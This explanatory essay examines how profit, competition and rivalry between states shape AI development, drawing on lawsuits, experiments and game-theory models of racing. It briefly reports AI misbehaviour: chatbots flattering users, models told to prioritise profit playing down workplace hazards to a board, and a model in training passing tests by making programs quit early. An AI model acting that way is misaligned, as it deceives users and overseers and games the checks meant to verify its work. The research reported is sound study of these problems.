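In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. Those results show that people still trusted the answers, but they don't show whether ads had changed the answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot that sometimes wove product promotions into its replies. Participants struggled to spot the promotions and tended to prefer the replies that contained them. OpenAI has ruled out ads of that kind, so the experiment provides little evidence about labelled ads, but it suggests that users' trust is a poor test of whether answers are independent of advertisers. A better test would put the same shopping questions to accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers favoured advertisers. OpenAI's announcements contain no such comparison.

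Advertising could also change a model's answers even if no advertiser pays for a particular reply. If the staff who tune the model also had to meet an ad revenue target, they might come to prefer versions that steer conversations towards shopping. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, therefore proposes independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that improve ads and those that shape the model's behaviour. That separation may become harder to keep, because OpenAI has told advertisers that it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach users inside ChatGPT.

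### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. Levy reported that Arizona also alleges the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends.

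The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models' behaviour matches human values. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that Florida had sued in June, when its attorney general accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings.

OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and that it will keep improving them. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported that in December 2025, 42 attorneys general had written to Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI as well as OpenAI.

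No court has ruled on the eight states' claims. Even if the states prove that conversations with ChatGPT harmed people, that won't prove a commercial aim caused the harm, because the fault might have been unintended. Internal messages and test results would be better evidence, especially if they showed staff choosing a more agreeable version because it kept people talking. A separate investigation may produce such evidence. In June a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on advertising, user engagement and sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

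### What happens when the instructions name profit?

Businesses that use a model write standing instructions for it, and many will name profit as the goal. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) tested how this affects eight models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products and read a document that paired an ambiguous warning, such as workplace injuries rising from one to two to four over three quarters, with reassurance from an in-house expert.

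In some of the 3,600 runs, the instructions included an extra three-sentence paragraph. The first sentence named profitability as the primary objective, and the last asked the model neither to escalate routine matters nor to miss serious ones. With the paragraph, models accepted the expert's reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often and recommended telling the board in 60.5% of runs, compared with 74.4% without it. Three models graded the answers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the eight models tested.

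The paragraph did more than name a goal, so a second experiment on four models used only the sentence about profit. That sentence raised the share of answers that dismissed risks by 8.3 percentage points. But telling the models to maximise efficiency or growth raised it by 9.7 points, so the effect is not specific to profit. Telling them to put safety first made almost no difference.

The three-sentence paragraph raised o4-mini's rate by 20.7 points but hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen3, which also come from profit-seeking companies. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer reduced the effect from about 20 points to 3.

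The result applies only to borderline cases, since every model raised the alarm when the danger was obvious. The experiment used one document at a time and models that were well behind the frontier by late 2026. It also tested instructions that a customer might write, not the developers' own choices in training. According to So, the result is a failure of alignment, because a company that asks for profit doesn't want its assistant to play down hazards. But a human manager with the same instructions might also send fewer borderline cases to the board, and the study had no human comparison group.

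### Would the faults appear without a profit motive?

Good evidence suggests that some of these faults come from imperfect training signals and would affect a nonprofit developer just as much. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that large models tended to agree with users' stated opinions even before any reinforcement learning, presumably because they had learned the habit from human writing. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people comparing answers sometimes preferred a well-written flattering one to a correct one. A nonprofit that trained a model on those preferences would also teach it to flatter.

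Some faults cost the developer money because customers don't want a model that has them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model in training that passed programming tests by making the program quit before it could fail. This happened because the reward depended on passing the tests, which doesn't guarantee that the software works.

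Commercial aims probably have more influence on which faults a company looks for and how quickly it fixes them. Customers complain about broken code, which gives the developer a strong reason to fix it. Flattery pleases the person who receives it, and OpenAI had no release test for it until the public noticed. Imperfect training signals can explain why GPT-4o learned to flatter, but not why OpenAI trusted users' approval over its own testers' doubts. The company may have sincerely mistaken approval for helpfulness rather than acted out of greed, but its business gave it little reason to question that assumption.

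### Why coding comes first

Coding is the area where what business customers want best matches what is easy to train. Businesses pay well for it, and a computer can run a program against tests thousands of times without a human rater, which isn't possible with advice about a marriage. A model that codes well also helps its developer build the next one.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost none in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Both figures are the company's own measures, and progress may not have increased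 as much as code output, because researchers must still wait for computing power to run their experiments.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman also set a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

Anthropic has described recursive self-improvement differently to the public and to investors. In June it told the public that the technology might make humans more likely to lose control of AI, and it urged an industry-wide pause (Fortune, 2026). By Mowshowitz's reading, its October filing presented the technology to investors as a commercial necessity and treated the difficulty of controlling models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. A company can consistently believe that a technology is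 dangerous and that the business will fail without it. But Anthropic's investors are paying partly for that technology, while the danger extends to everyone else.

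## Why would a company go faster than it thinks safe?

Suppose two companies have each finished an AI model and would like three more months to test it. If both test, each earns $6 billion. If one releases immediately while the other tests, the first takes most of the customers and earns $8 billion, and the second earns $2 billion. If both release immediately, they share the market, but faults that testing would have caught cost them money, and each earns $4 billion.

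| Earnings in $ billion | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 6, B 6 | A 2, B 8 |
| **A releases now** | A 8, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

A earns $2 billion more by releasing now, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both release, and each earns $4 billion instead of the $6 billion it would have earned if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on how each side ranks the outcomes, not on the exact figures, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out about a similar table. But the paper objects to using such a table for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It objects partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race, whereas in the table A's choice has no effect on B's.

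### What the table leaves out

Real companies release models several times a year, so B can respond to what A does. If A releases early once, B might release early from then on. A would gain $2 billion now and lose $2 billion on every later release. This would leave A worse off overall if it values each release more than half as much as the one before it.

The threat works only if B notices. If B needs two releases to find out, A collects the extra $2 billion twice before the punishment starts. Restraint is then worthwhile for A only if it values each release at more than about 71% of the one before.

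The table also omits the risk of disaster. Suppose an accident could wipe out both companies' earnings, with a 30% chance if one company skips testing and a 50% chance if both do. If B tests, A now expects $5.6 billion from releasing early and $6 billion from testing. If B releases early, A expects $2 billion from releasing early and $1.4 billion from testing. A's best choice is now to copy B. Both testing and both releasing early are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither company would gain by changing its choice alone. If the chances of disaster were only 10% and 20%, releasing early would again be the better choice for A whatever B did.

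Whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely a disaster is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company that was sure its rivals would pause would carry on. But when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he replied, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, their problem is closer to the game with two equilibria, although they gave up nothing by saying so.

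Formal work on such races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, better information about everyone's capabilities can also do so. But each team chooses only once, so no team can respond when a rival slows down. Several newer theories allow such responses.

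### When does pacing pay?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, each company picks a speed between zero and one at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research and institutions also advance, at a steady speed g below one, so a company at full speed advances faster than they do.

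There is no danger as long as the most capable system in the industry stays at or below this safety threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters arrive, so a hazard of 0.1 a year means a roughly 10% chance of disaster over one year.

Until a disaster happens, company i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. The number α measures how fast a company's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow when they advance together.

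Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both companies race, each one's profit grows by 20% a year, because its own progress adds 50% and its rival's subtracts 30%. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety does, they move at half the speed and profits grow by 10%. Racing together therefore adds (1−g)(α−β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to yearly growth, but it also exposes the companies to the hazard, which lowers expected future profits just as slower growth would. Pacing together pays at least as much as racing together when the hazard is 0.1 or more.

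If the companies discount future profits at 30% a year, joint pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or five times current annual profit. Joint racing is worth 1/(0.3 + λ − 0.2). Fudenberg and Koh's theorem then gives three regions, and the table shows one example of each.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster within a year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
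| 0.05 | 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 14% | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 26% | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, both companies would be better off pacing, yet they may race. Suppose they are level and B will race whatever A does. If A slows down, it gives up growth without making a disaster any less likely, because B's system keeps climbing above the safety threshold. A therefore does better to race, and the same reasoning applies to B if it expects A to race. Passing the 0.1 mark makes pacing possible, but both companies racing remains an equilibrium.

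A company can reduce the danger alone only when it is ahead. A leader that slows down at the safety threshold faces no risk until its rival overtakes it. In the example, the leader gives up (1−g)α, or 0.25, of yearly growth by doing so. When both companies slow down, each loses less because it regains 0.15 from its rival's slower progress. Slowing down is worthwhile against a rival that always races only when the hazard exceeds 0.25, and racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

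The incentive that keeps a race going can be very small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that never slows.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs in the example fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1, because the companies give up less growth to stay safe. Delay makes pacing harder, because if capabilities are already far above the threshold, companies have to give up too much while they wait for safety to catch up. Companies that would have paced from a safe start will then race.

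Even perfect cooperation between the companies might not satisfy the public. In this theory, a disaster costs the companies only their future profits. At a hazard of 0.05, both companies prefer racing, although it gives a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. People who own no shares and would lose their lives or their democracy in a disaster would probably want pacing at a much lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they counted such losses as their own.

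### Why hidden systems make pacing harder

In the middle region, a company tempted to break away holds back because its rival would respond by racing too. Secrecy weakens this threat. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. By the time the rival responds, the company that broke away has a lasting lead.

With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, their formula allows pacing only if the delay is at most about 22 months. At a hazard of 0.11, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about four months. A company may therefore gain by committing to show its internal progress. One way is to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

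The calculation assumes that an undeployed system earns nothing and endangers nobody. That is doubtful now that companies use their newest systems to build the next ones. If a system speeds up research before it is deployed, keeping it secret is worth more to the company and is more dangerous for everyone else than the calculation implies.

Faster monitoring can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, treats stopping as permanent and lets each company suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. For levels of trust in between, Fudenberg and Koh found that faster monitoring can at first tempt each company to keep going and stop second, because it expects to learn quickly if its rival stops. If both do this, neither stops early.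 The temptation disappears only when monitoring is faster still.

### How much faster does competition make them?

The economist Gan tries to estimate the extra speed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan's scenario covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. They spend 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. Slower progress can reduce the danger because it gives safety knowledge more time to build up.

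The companies hurry for two reasons. First, they are competing for commercial leadership, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Each gain comes at a rival's expense, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the contest. Second, much of the risk is an externality, because a disaster at any company would destroy the future value of all three, while each company counts only its own third of the loss.

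When the companies race, they put 50% of their compute into research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of disaster. A common rule that maximised their joint value would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut that chance to 6%, but it would still not account for losses to anyone other than the companies.

A racing company goes faster because it demands a larger safety gain for each month of delay. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25%, which makes up for getting their money later. A racing company accepts it only if the total hazard falls by 8.3%. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from the same impatience, 0.5 from the hazard the company ignores and 7.5 from the contest.

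The contest's share of the extra danger depends on which force is removed first. If the contest is removed first, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's 6%. If companies first count all the danger that their own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the total gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is about 65%. The forces multiply each other, since a company that ignores two thirds of the danger will also take more risk to win the contest.

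### Halving research barely slows it down

Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff shows how hard it is to slow AI by moderate cuts. If x is the share of compute that goes to research and T is the number of months, then with Gan's inputs:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At a share of 50%, the square root is 1 and T is 18 months. If the company halves the share to 25%, the square root becomes 1.414. The bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or 3.586. T is therefore 12 times the base-2 logarithm of 3.586, or 22.1 months.

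Halving the share of computing power used for research gains about four months. Gan assumes that half the computing power still produces about 71% of the progress. The company's total computing power also doubles every six months, so the smaller share soon provides as much as the larger one did before.

To reach 69 months, the companies would have to cut research from 50% of their compute to 0.06%, which is close to a halt. If governments would accept at most a year's delay, the best common rule would allow 7.7% of compute for research and leave a 47% chance of disaster. Gan's figures therefore support a common limit, but they suggest a mild one would leave much of the danger in place.

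### Four ways the race might change

Gan also calculates what would happen with more companies, open publication, restraint by one company, or audits.

- **More companies.** Two racing companies would put 11% of their compute into research, three would put in 50%, and four or five would use all the compute not reserved for safety. The chance of disaster rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%. These figures assume that each newcomer brings its own compute but that the industry's total hazard would stay the same if everyone's research share did. If each newcomer instead brings its own extra hazard, companies may research less as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.
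- **Open publication.** If every company published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead and the contest would vanish. Each company's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would count all the danger it added. In theory they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is later and less complete, and it also reaches foreign rivals. Gan's disaster is an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the calculation leaves out people who might misuse what the companies publish.
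- **Restraint by one company.** If one of the three cut its research to 0.06%, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster would fall to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Smaller acts of restraint may get no response at all. With a smaller commercial prize, rivals might even speed up.
- **Audits without a speed limit.** The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, asks for safety audits but does not limit speed. In Gan's calculation it would leave the incentive to race unchanged. Even if audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies would respond by putting the other 75% into research. The chance of disaster would fall to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common speed rule accompanied the same safety effort.

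The audit result is less discouraging than Gan suggests. The fall from 75% to 54% is slightly larger than the improvement when one company nearly stops its research. But it depends on a fivefold increase in safety effort, which an audit that only checks existing controls would not produce.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

As Gan says, the inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months, the 75% chance of disaster and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that companies racing at full speed put half their compute into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The strong contest therefore follows from that assumption.

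The result depends heavily on how much a head start counts. If it counted half as much, racing companies would put 8% of their compute into research and the chance of disaster would be 49%. If it counted twice as much, they would raise that share to the limit, and the chance of disaster would be 81%. The real value of a head start is uncertain, though OpenAI's loss of its lead in revenue shows that a leader can be overtaken.

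Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of disaster at full speed. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. On average it accounts for 44%, so the ignored hazard becomes the larger cause.

For some inputs the model does not fit. No strength of contest makes 50% research an equilibrium if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or if the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12%. Gan acknowledges that surveys of AI researchers report typical estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figure for one should probably be higher. Companies can still race when the model does not fit. When Gan kept the contest at its original strength and shortened the takeoff to a year, they raced up to the limit.

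A more basic weakness is that the theory leaves revenue out of the companies' goals. Using 95% of compute for research looks possible only because the companies don't have to cover their costs with the remaining 5%. A company with Anthropic's commitments could not do this for long. The need for revenue would hold back some of the research, but customers who pay for the newest AI also give companies a reason to hurry.

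### Does more competition always mean less safety?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of companies in a different way. In their theory, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each company divides its share between speed and safety. With more companies, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

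When there are enough companies, they race to build AGI even though each expects it to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of earning the company that builds it $100 billion, and a 50% chance of causing a disaster that costs every company $200 billion. The winner expects a gain of $50 billion and a loss of $100 billion, so it is $50 billion worse off than if nobody built AGI. A company that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects to lose $100 billion. Each company would therefore rather build AGI than let a rival build it, though it would most prefer that nobody did.

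In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Bueno de Mesquita concludes that industry-wide rules may serve the interests of companies that ask for regulation while building as fast as they can, by relieving them of the pressure to cut safety.

The same theory complicates proposals to restrict compute. More resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few companies, because each can do more safety work alongside its research, but they make it more dangerous when the market is crowded. Fewer, richer companies might reduce the risk of an accident, but they would also bring the industry closer to market dominance.

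Competition has the opposite effect on some everyday faults. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one AI developer that supplies several competing businesses. A travel agency, for instance, could lose money or reputation if its chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits.

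The developer may still invest too little in safety, because it has to bargain over its fees and cannot capture all the savings that a safer AI model brings its customers. In Tsoy's theory, minimum safety standards raise this investment, although very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which explains much of the disagreement with the other theories. The travel agency pays for its chatbot's mistakes, so it has a reason to prevent them. In those other theories, a company that causes a disaster also ruins its rivals, but it has no reason to take their losses into account.

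### What people do in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people recruited online play a similar game for money, and 340 completed it. Participants played in pairs, each as a technology company, and repeatedly chose between "Safe", which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe", which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

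The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Each player had an incentive to be only slightly more reckless than the other. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. If one player chose Unsafe once and the other never did, the first would win outright and could expect about 99 units, even in the 90% group. If both always chose Unsafe in that group, each could expect about 7 units.

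Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The clearest other pattern was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the other player had just chosen it. This fits the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals, but it doesn't prove that one player's move caused the next.

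The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is weaker. In the simplest analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Falling behind seemed to matter only when the analysis accounted for previous moves. Even then, the link appeared mainly among players who had just chosen Safe, and it was barely statistically significant. The experiment also did not test how people behave when a disaster would ruin both sides, because a reckless winner could lose only their own money.

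*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) tested seven language models on the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human figure of 56%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, whereas the human players showed all eleven that the researchers identified. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its games fitted none of the eleven.

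These rates do not show which AI is the most cautious, because it is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly with a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the story around the same game shifted that model's Unsafe rate by up to 34 percentage points. Simulated races between language models are therefore poor evidence about what companies will do.

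### Why the theories disagree

In the theories of a shared disaster, a company that slows down bears the whole loss itself, while much of the danger remains. The theories differ on how much safety it gains. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends only on the most capable system in the industry, so when two companies are level, one that slows down achieves nothing unless the other follows. Gan assumes that every company's system adds its own danger, so one company's restraint helps a little even if its rivals ignore it. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is better if most of the risk comes from the newest capabilities, and Gan's is better if it comes from ordinary carelessness at each company.

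They also disagree about whether a voluntary agreement could last. Gan concludes that a pledge to slow down would collapse, but in Gan's theory each company picks one research share for the whole takeoff, so nobody can punish cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's theory, companies can respond at any time, and an agreement can hold if the hazard is high enough and cheating quickly becomes visible. The same difference may explain why information was harmful in the 2016 theory and is often helpful in the newer ones. Teams that choose only once can use information about a rival to decide how much safety to give up, but not to reward restraint.

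All of these theories leave out a likely problem, that the companies may disagree about the danger. In the worked example, suppose A believes the hazard is 0.15 a year and B believes it is 0.05. A would pace if B did. But B expects to do better by racing whatever A does, so B races, and A's best response is to race too. B's lower estimate of the danger therefore leads A to go faster than A thinks safe.

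## How does rivalry between states change the incentives?

A government could make its AI companies slow down. It has less reason to do so if it believes that a rival state would then take the lead, and companies that want to go faster have good reason to encourage that belief.

Companies need governments for contracts, access to electricity grids, permission to sell abroad and protection from rules they dislike. In December 2025, for example, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Governments need companies because the best models are commercial. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, fell out with Anthropic in February 2026, he used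 the government's leverage by threatening to exclude the company as a security risk. But he also threatened to force it to supply its models because they were essential to national security, which acknowledged that the company had leverage too.

### The argument for staying ahead of China

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives one of the fullest arguments that democracies must lead in AI. He expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" soon, and thinks a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II marines. He also argues that AI could make repression permanent, because automated drones might obey unlawful orders that soldiers would refuse. He therefore wants democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries.

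OpenAI's Sam Altman has made a similar case since 2024, as has former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The argument also affects policy. In spring 2026, Trump delayed an order on the voluntary reporting of new models, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

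The argument rewards speed because a lead is relative, so no level of capability makes it safe for a country to stop. Almost any safety rule takes time, and its opponents can say the delay helps China. The argument also suits American developers commercially, since chip controls handicap their Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make it wrong or insincere. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, although an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, which suggests he cares about more than speed.

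One good reply is that a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. A country nine months ahead could use six of them for testing and still be first, but if it treats every month of delay as a defeat, its lead adds no safety. This reply counts against using the argument to oppose delay, but not against chip controls, because denying chips to China is compatible with pacing development at home and may even make it easier.

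*Against racing to AGI* gave another reply, that racing provokes the rival. Export controls, for instance, give China a stronger reason to build its own chips. A third reply is that a democratic lead protects freedom only if the leading democracy limits its own use of AI. Amodei accepts this and wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter

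In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026; first version December 2025) argues that two states might not hold back even if the possible disaster were very bad.

In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI. Deployment costs the leader I and works safely with probability π, in which case the leader wins a prize worth V and the follower gets nothing. If it goes wrong, both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

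- Leader: πV − (1−π)D − I
- Follower: −(1−π)D

The leader does better than the follower by πV − I. The size of the disaster, D, doesn't affect this difference, because a state suffers the disaster whether it leads or follows. If π is 80%, the prize V is 100, I is 40 and D is 1,000, with V, I and D in the same unit of value, the leader does better by 40.

| Who deploys | Expected payoff to one state |
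|---|---|
| It deploys first | −160 |
| Its rival deploys first | −200 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 |

Like the companies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' theory, each state would rather deploy than let its rival do so, though both would prefer that nobody did. With these numbers, a state would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 50, but it expects to gain only if the prize exceeds 300. Tan calls the range between 50 and 300 the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a disaster leaves the lower limit at 50 and raises the upper limit to 550, so a worse disaster widens the region. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that does not attack can expect to survive, and a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

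A state that thinks it can deploy AI more safely than its rival has another reason to race. Suppose it gives itself an 80% chance of deploying safely and its rival 70%. Even if the prize is worth nothing, it then expects to lose 240 by deploying first and 300 by following. The people most afraid of a disaster may therefore be the most eager to deploy first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk.

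The result depends on each state assuming that its rival will deploy. In the example, a state that was sure its rival would wait would also wait, since waiting would yield zero and deploying −160. In a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, states choose before the race is under way, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan acknowledges this difference but assumes that the real race has already begun. Tan's main result also comes from a single comparison at the moment of deployment, so it does not account for retaliation or for an agreement that both sides can check.

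The winner-takes-all assumption matters just as much. If the follower kept about 45% of the prize, each state in the example would wait until the prize reached 550, the point at which deployment benefits the two states combined. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders, so in today's market the follower keeps much of the prize. Nobody knows whether that would hold for AGI. The model therefore gives good reason to doubt that fear of disaster alone will stop a race, but little reason to think that states cannot agree to stop.

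### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's military contract directly raised the question of limits within a democracy. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the military had it.

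That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons, and it argued that surveillance laws were written before AI could combine scattered data about people. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

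The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then ordered military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence, and announced that it was a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon had never applied this label to an American company, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The Pentagon made the designation formal in early March under two laws. On 4 March the official negotiating with Anthropic still wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here".

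OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reported that OpenAI had asked the government to offer every developer the same terms and had opposed the label for Anthropic. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters, and could check that nobody crossed its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 2 March it added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought commercially, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Altman conceded that the hurried deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

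Anthropic and OpenAI had drawn similar red lines but planned to enforce them differently. Anthropic's wording was stricter, while OpenAI kept more technical control. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier would interfere with a model during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement looks no safer for it than Anthropic's.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the designations rested on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

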